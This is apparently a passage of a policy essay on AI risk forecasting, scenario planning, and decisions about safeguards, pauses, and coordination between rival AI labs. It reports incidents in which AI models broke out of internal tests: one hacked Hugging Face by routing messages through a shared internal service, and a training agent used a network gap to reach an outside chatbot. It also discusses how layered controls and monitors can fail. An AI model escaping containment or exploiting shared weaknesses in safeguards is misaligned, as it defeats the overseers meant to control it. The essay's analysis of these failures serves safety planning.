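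Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. They also treat the general move toward earlier AGI dates as a strong signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all show it. Their warning weakens that signal, since people who forecast on Metaculus can read the surveys and the models, and the three methods may partly reflect the same opinion.

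Individual forecasters also shift their estimates together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, moved to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. They work together, so their forecasts should not be counted as two independent views.

Wack would have asked what the shared picture left out. His planners saw the oil shock coming once they asked why a producer might want to leave oil in the ground. A similar question here is what makes a skill easy for AI to learn. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives part of the answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, has produced much of the progress in mathematics and coding. It works best where a computer can check the answer, and poorly where success is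 vaguely defined or takes years to confirm.

Someone who saw Olympiad mathematics in 2022 as a checkable task rather than a mark of genius would have had a reason to give a gold medal more than a 2.3% chance. This is easy to say in hindsight, and it doesn't explain the reading test, but it shows how reperception could improve a forecast. Seeing tasks this way gives a reason to expect faster progress on checkable tasks than on those that depend on judgment, a difference that raising every probability would miss. METR's November tests fit that expectation so far. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff found none of the results useful.

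Cotra's change of mind in March may have been an overcorrection. Testing this requires using her new view to make forecasts that differ from her old ones, then scoring both.

Events seem to have changed forecasters' minds more than argument did. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the institute's panel rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to the impact of the credit card and 10 to that of the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. This doesn't show that the tournament's two sides are converging on extinction, which is a separate question.

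Waiting for events is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe, and Wack wrote scenarios so that managers could learn sooner. The institute could test whether scenarios do this for AI by randomly splitting its panel in two. One half would read a scenario built on the difference between checkable and uncheckable tasks, and the other half would read an equally long article about AI. If the scenario group's forecasts scored better a year later, changing people's picture of AI would have improved their probabilities, at least over that period.

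Scenarios can't supply evidence that companies keep private, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Two years of progress at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace and 8 months at 3 times. An outside forecaster has little way of telling which is closer to the truth, however well she understands AI.

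## Which AI risk decisions need a probability

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI even when they have only rough probabilities and much of the best evidence is private. Some of these decisions would be the same for any reasonable probability. Others depend less on the probability than on whether someone notices a danger in time or whether rivals will act together.

### When a better number changes nothing

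Suppose a safeguard costs 2 units and halves the chance of an accident that would cost 100. If the chance of the accident is 10%, the safeguard cuts it to 5% and so prevents an average loss of 5. At 4%, it prevents an average loss of 2, which equals its cost, so 4% is the threshold probability above which the safeguard is worth its cost.

| Chance of the accident | Average loss prevented | Gain after paying 2 |
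|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4% | 2 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 10 | 8 |

If credible estimates run from 5% to 20%, the company should buy the safeguard, and a better forecast wouldn't change that decision. But a better forecast could change it if the estimates run from 1% to 10%. Suppose the company thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right. If it buys the safeguard without finding out which is right, it gains 0.75 on average. If it found out first, it would buy only in the 10% case and gain 1.5 on average, so it should pay up to 0.75 to find out.

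A probability doesn't help if nobody has thought of the safeguard. When the estimates range from 5% to 20%, a better forecast is worth nothing, but a scenario that reveals the safeguard is worth between 0.5 and 8 units.

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The same arithmetic shows when that difference matters. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units, a measure that halves its chance is worth 0.19 units to the superforecaster and 1.5 to the expert. Both should accept a measure that costs less than 0.19 units and reject one that costs more than 1.5, so they disagree only about measures that cost something in between. If extinction is counted as ten times worse, both limits are ten times higher.

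### Finding where a plan fails

In robust decision making, the question of probability comes last. Lempert and Popper trace the method to their work at RAND in the early 1990s on problems including climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. They look for actions that would do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a very wide range of futures. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

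Analysts start with a plan and test it against many possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it fails and describe them as a scenario. Then they ask whether those conditions are likely enough to matter, and whether a different plan would work better under them. In van der Heijden's wind-tunnelling, by contrast, planners write the scenarios first.

Suppose an agency plans to inspect every advanced AI model before its release and can inspect 20 a year. There could be 1 to 10 companies, each releasing 1 to 6 models a year, which makes 60 combinations. The plan fails in 22 of them, all with at least four companies that each release at least three models. This doesn't mean the plan has a 37% chance of failing, because nobody has said the combinations are equally likely.

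But the agency now only has to judge whether the chance of failure is high enough to justify hiring more inspectors. If hiring enough of them to prevent a failure would cost 2 units and a failure would cost 25, they are worth hiring when the chance of failure is above 8%. Officials who disagree about the exact chance may still agree that it is higher than that.

The method can't find a failure that the analysts left out of their model. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they broke out of an internal test, so an inspection before release would have come too late, however many inspectors the agency had. The agency's 60 futures differ only in how many models need inspecting, so they would never reveal this problem. Someone has to notice that a model can be dangerous even before it is released.

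### Stopping a model and restarting it

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in the network settings meant to keep it offline and used that gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours before staff stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

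Stopping one job does little harm compared with letting an AI system loose on the internet, so nobody needed a careful probability to justify stopping it. The decision depended on recognizing the situation and having someone ready to act. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Pausing a whole research program is much more disruptive. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. It had already slowed down in August, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as the background to that decision: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the largest planned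 training runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. In both months, OpenAI was responding to something its staff had observed.

The decision to restart depends more on probability, because reviewers have to judge how likely another escape is after the repairs. OpenAI wants them to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

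OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The company relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it.

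If each of the four layers has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If one weakness can defeat all four, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. In the July incident, the models used a single internal service both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate and to reach the internet. A reviewer who had imagined that route would have had good reason to raise her estimate. A scenario can improve a probability estimate by showing that two protections share a weakness.

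OpenAI's rival Anthropic faced a similar question in August and decided against a pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. The decision therefore depended on how likely the safeguards were to hold.

### How much risk to accept

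The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The company has to recognize when a model has reached a capability level, and tests can help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that Astra reached the higher "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

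"Sufficiently minimized" is harder to apply. One reviewer might take it to mean a 1% chance of disaster and another a chance of one in a million. They could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether to release it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves the threshold open, since each company defines and justifies the level of risk it will accept.

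Deciding how much risk to accept requires both a probability and agreement among the people who would bear the risk. A regulator could set a limit in its rules, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year. Companies would then be arguing about the same standard, though none could yet show convincingly that it had met the limit.

A numerical limit can also hide a danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 per year. Officials could estimate the remaining risks perfectly and still miss an AI danger three years away.

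Many companies decide in advance what they will do if a model gains a certain ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready. These rules don't require a forecast of when the ability will appear, but somebody still has to judge which abilities make a disaster likely enough to justify stopping.

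The rule also depends on noticing the problem. OpenAI tested one monitoring system by replaying situations in which a model had already misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and what it missed was minor. This is good evidence that it recognizes kinds of failure OpenAI has seen before, but weaker evidence that it would recognize new ones.

### Dividing research money

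Decisions about research money need probabilities more than most, because money spent on one danger can't go to another. Suppose a funder has money for only one of two projects. One would cut the chance of a major AI cyberattack from 10% to 9%. The attack would do 40 units of damage, so the project would prevent 0.4 units on average. The other project would halve the chance of an AI-designed pandemic that would do 100 units of damage. It is the better choice if the pandemic's chance without the project is above 0.8%.

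If credible estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, the funder has a difficult choice. Someone who has just spent two hours in a game about an AI-designed virus may not notice the difficulty, because the pandemic now seems real. A serious objection to changing people's perspectives without discussing odds is that scarce money may go to whichever danger they can picture most vividly.

This can happen to a whole government. American emergency planners used 15 scenarios to list the capabilities the country needed, and Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 were about terrorism, which skewed the list. If the planners had ranked capabilities by the number of scenarios in which each helped, one useful only against terrorists could have scored 12, and one useful only in the other three scenarios at most 3, however often those emergencies occurred.

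Nobody can estimate the value of a project that nobody has proposed, so probabilities can't guide every research funding decision. A funder could set aside some money for people who look for new dangers and safeguards, and judge those people later by whether they found any worth pursuing.

Funders also don't need to agree. If one trusts the superforecasters and another trusts the experts, they will support different projects, which gives the field some protection if either group is wrong.

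### Preparing for an emergency

Emergency planners can learn a lot from a scenario without knowing its probability. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency would have the legal power to shut the computers down. If nobody knows, the government has found a weakness, and naming a lead agency costs very little.

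Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of robust decision making to such questions, but they compare scenarios by hand instead of with a computer model. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three features that a scenario could have or lack, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with different combinations of these features.

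They then rated 13 of 65 actions a government might need to take. For each scenario, they asked whether the action would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then ranked the actions under several decision rules. One favored actions that help without doing much damage, and another counted only actions that were indispensable in the most severe scenarios.

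Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on both before its officials agreed on the odds. But under a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use ranked first, at 32%.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as illustrative because their own team supplied the ratings and rated each action at most twice. They also say the method puts actions in order of priority but does not produce a budget.

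It may be hard to budget for each action separately. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 actions were indispensable, so a government that prepared for only 11 of them might spend a great deal and still fail. Preparing for the full set may be expensive enough that officials do need to know whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%.

An accurate probability can't fix a plan made for the wrong kind of crisis, though. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and a pandemic came. But the plans had not allowed for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. A forecaster who had given a pandemic a high probability would have earned a good score without revealing this gap. Forecasters could have estimated the chance of symptomless spread, but only if someone had first thought to ask about it.

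### One company's managers and a field of rivals

Wack had to persuade only Shell's top managers, who shared one purpose and could cancel a refinery if they changed their minds about oil. The people who make decisions about AI work for rival companies and governments with different interests. The public would suffer much of the damage from a disaster, but most people have no say in whether a company trains or releases a model.

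This changes the calculation even when everyone agrees on the probability. The safeguard in the earlier example costs 2 units and halves the chance of a loss of 100. If the company would bear only 10 of those 100 units, the safeguard is worth its cost to the company only when the chance of the accident is above 40%. For society as a whole, the threshold is still 4%. At a probability of 10%, the public should want the safeguard, but a company that counts only its own losses should refuse it. A scenario might make the company's managers care more about other people, but a law that made the company pay for the damage would be more reliable.

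Rivalry between companies causes a separate problem. Suppose two companies each believe there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100 units. A company that pauses loses 2 units. If only one pauses, the chance of disaster falls to 9%, because the other carries on. This reduces the pausing company's expected loss from disaster by 1 unit, which is less than the 2 it loses by pausing. If both pause, the chance falls to 5%, which reduces each company's expected loss from disaster by 5 units, more than the 2 it loses by pausing.

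These companies already agree about the danger, so neither a better forecast nor a more persuasive scenario would help much. Each needs to know that the other will pause. If a company could gain more than 2 extra units by carrying on while its rival paused, trust would not be enough and the agreement would need penalties.

Real companies are in a similar position. Mengesha and colleagues report that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop, arguing that technical work inside individual companies will not be enough.

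On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a company be required to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

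Mengesha and colleagues note from climate negotiations that a dispute over where to set a limit can prevent joint action. If AI companies tried to base the limit on the probability of a disaster, they might argue for years about whether it was 1% or 10%. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. Companies that disagree about the odds could all accept that losing this ability would be a reason to stop. They would still need a test of this ability that every company trusted, and someone with the power to stop a company that failed it.
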